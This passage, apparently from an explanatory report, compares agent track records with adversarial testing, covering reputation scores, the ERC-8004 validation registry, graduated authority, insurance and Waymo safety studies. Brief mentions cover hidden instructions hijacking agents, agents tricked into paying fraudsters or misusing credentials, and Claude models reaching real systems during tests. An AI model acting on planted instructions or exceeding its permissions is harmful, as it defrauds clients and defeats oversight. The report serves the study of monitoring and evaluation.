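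AgentReputation gives an invented example of choosing an agent to audit the security of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and ten security audits checked only by scanners. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate, and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate under expert review. AgentReputation ignores the debugging tasks and chooses the newer agent, whereas a single overall score would probably favour the first.

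That is a sensible choice between the two, but the second agent may not be good enough either, and the client might do better to hire neither. It failed about one audit in seven, and with only 30 audits its true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. A marketplace also can't use the ranking of checks to work out whether one expert review is worth three scans or 300.

AgentReputation uses adversarial testing mainly to check finished work. An expert who attacks code an agent has written learns whether that code is secure, but not whether a hidden instruction could have hijacked the agent while writing it. For the invoice agent, a marketplace would need a separate card for attacks on the agent itself. Chishti and colleagues suggest giving newcomers demonstration tasks and restricted first jobs, and changing the tests so that agents can't prepare for known ones. They present AgentReputation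 as a concept and report no experiments with it.

### The ERC-8004 validation registry

ERC-8004 has registries for identity, feedback and validation, and the third could hold the results of adversarial tests. According to Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), anyone can request a check of an agent. The requester chooses the validator, adds a label and can attach a test specification. The validator posts a score from 0 to 100 to the public ledger. A firm could ask a security company to send the invoice agent 500 forged invoices and publish the result.

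Because the requester chooses the validator, an operator could pick a lenient one. The operator could also have several validators test the agent privately, then request a public check only from the one that gave the best result. The permanent record would stop the operator from deleting a bad public score, but it wouldn't show failures in private tests. Clients would need to judge the validator and the test specification as well as the score.

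The methods that De Rossi and colleagues name for the registry address a different problem, which is whether an agent ran the computation it was supposed to run. In one, other parties rerun the agent's work and can lose a deposit if they report the result falsely. The others use cryptographic proofs or secure hardware. These methods can catch an operator who secretly uses a cheaper model, but an agent that ran the promised model and paid a fraudster would still pass, because they don't check whether its decision was right.

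The validation registry was not in production use in the first half of 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), updated in late April, lists it only on test networks while its designers finish the part that deals with secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment on the main networks they studied up to 13 May. In mid-July, 0G Labs (2026), which runs its own blockchain, described deploying the standard's production contracts, but only for the identity and reputation registries. None of these sources reports a launch later in the year, so they provide no public record of validation scores to compare with later failures.

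### Reputation that widens authority by steps

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, describes using reputation to decide how much an agent may do. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority. An agent that is trusted little faces mandatory oversight and limits on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention.

For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent could get standing permission if it belongs to an organisation, holds a current safety certificate or has a high enough reputation score. A good record could therefore stand in for a missing certificate. For high-stakes tasks, none of these would be enough. The agent would get access only for the task at hand, and a person or third party might have to approve it. Tomašev and colleagues propose these limits because an attacker can trick an agent with valid credentials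 into misusing them.

The invoice agent's record could therefore be enough to let it sort receipts, but it would need separate approval to pay a new bank account. If it hired another agent to read scanned invoices, it could pass on its permission to read those files but not its permission to make payments, so an attack on the second agent would do less damage.

If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, a "circuit breaker" immediately cancels its permissions and those it has passed to other agents. Its reliability depends heavily on how the score is calculated. As in the earlier examples, the circuit breaker could miss a real theft, because a theft after 1,200 jobs barely lowers a beta score. It could also trip on a rival's false rating, because one extreme rating can badly distort a plain average of ERC-8004 ratings. A proven theft should therefore cancel permissions directly, and a bad rating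 should count only after a check that the job was real.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a framework, not a deployed system, and set no numerical thresholds for each level of authority. The payment caps calculated earlier, which rise with the number of clean jobs, are one way to set them. A firm could also require a new round of adversarial testing at each step, because higher limits make the agent a more attractive target.

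### Standards and insurance

An insurer has a financial reason to combine the two kinds of evidence, since it loses money if it misjudges an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links insurance for AI agents to certification, introduced the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard calls for independent technical tests, including adversarial ones, at least every three months. Regular testing suits software that changes often better than a single test before release, but an agent that updates monthly could still go through two or three versions between tests.

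The invoice agent shows why a premium is hard to set. If one invoice in 1,000 is an attack, the expected loss from attacks is $0.20 per invoice, or $40 a month. The clean record of 1,200 jobs still allows for severe failures on ordinary invoices, which could cost an average of up to $25 per invoice, or $5,000 a month. An insurer with no other evidence couldn't tell whether a fair monthly premium was closer to $40 or $5,000.

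Pooling would help. An insurer covering 1,000 similar agents would see 200,000 invoices a month, and if failures were independent, one month without a claim would put the upper bound at about 1 in 67,000. But if the agents shared a model, one new forgery could lead to hundreds of claims at once.

Claims could also fill a gap in marketplace records. A client who discovers a fraud six months after accepting a job has little reason to change a rating, but good reason to claim on a policy. Even a small fraudulent payment that nobody would bother to dispute on a marketplace could be recorded through a claim. Claims have their own biases, because clients don't report losses below the excess and some make false claims. They would be useful for checking the tests only if each one included the agent's version and its latest test results.

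### AI developers

AI developers often have both kinds of evidence about the same model. After Claude models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar behaviour. The company learned from the tests what to look for, and the search gave some indication of whether the problem had occurred elsewhere. A marketplace could also search its logs whenever a test revealed a new weakness.

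OpenAI's replay experiment came closer to comparing the two kinds of evidence directly. Replay is a kind of test, and for GPT-5.4 its forecasts were on average no better than assuming the rates would match those in the previous model's production record. The replay forecasts did better than that assumption when rates had changed substantially.

This suggests that a production record is a good guide while little changes, and that tests become more useful when a new version behaves differently. A forecast that used both might beat either one, but the experiment didn't try combining them. Its test also replayed ordinary use, so the experiment doesn't show how much adversarial results would add.

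### Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much longer record than any agent for hire. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the cars' crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same cities. It estimates that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). By September 2025, the company's published total had reached 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires.

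Waymo also tests its cars on rare situations without waiting for them to happen. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, rebuilt 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, as simulations and replaced one of the vehicles with a simulated Waymo car. The Waymo car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle.

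The later 85% doesn't confirm the 82%, because the simulations covered fatal crashes in one suburb, while the road record covers serious injuries in several cities. The simulated crashes also all came from human driving, so they couldn't reveal a mistake that only a driverless car would make. Testing an AI agent on frauds that once fooled human clerks has the same limit.

Waymo has advantages that an invoice agent lacks. Serious crashes are hard to hide, the law requires companies to report many of them, and decades of data on human drivers provide a benchmark. Other drivers also don't study the cars for weaknesses to steal from them. Even so, these two studies report the road record and the simulations separately and don't test whether combining them predicts crashes better.

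### Has anyone shown that combining them works?

None of the schemes above comes with evidence that combining the record with the tests predicts later failures better than using either alone. SwarmScore is the only agent proposal with a stated plan to check its predictions, and its draft gives no results. Stone intends to measure the correlation between agents' safety scores and their real incidents after 90 days, and to review the whole test library if r², the share of the variation in incidents that the scores account for, is below 0.3.

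That threshold could reject a useful test. Suppose half of the agents on a marketplace are risky and half are safe, and the safety test classifies them all correctly. In 90 days, 1% of the risky agents have an incident, compared with 0.1% of the safe ones. A client would want to know about a tenfold difference in risk, yet r² would be only about 0.004, because nearly all the agents in both groups have no incident. Comparing incident rates between the groups would be more informative.

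Stone's check would also leave out the combination of the two kinds of evidence. To test the combination, a marketplace could save three forecasts for each agent on the same day, one from the record, one from the tests and one from both. After 90 days, independent auditors would look for severe failures without seeing the forecasts. If each agent did 600 jobs in that time and failed severely once in 10,000 jobs on average, about 60 of 1,000 agents would have a severe failure, which might be enough to show a large difference between the forecasts. In a marketplace with 50 agents, only about three would have one.

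The forecasts could also affect the outcomes they predict. If clients gave low-scoring agents only small jobs and checked them closely, those agents might have fewer severe failures than high-scoring ones, and an accurate score would look useless. The eBay experiment by Nosko and Tadelis, which changed the search ranking for a random group of buyers, suggests a way around this. A marketplace could rank agents by both kinds of evidence for randomly chosen clients and by the transaction record alone for the rest, keep payment limits the same for everyone, and compare the losses.
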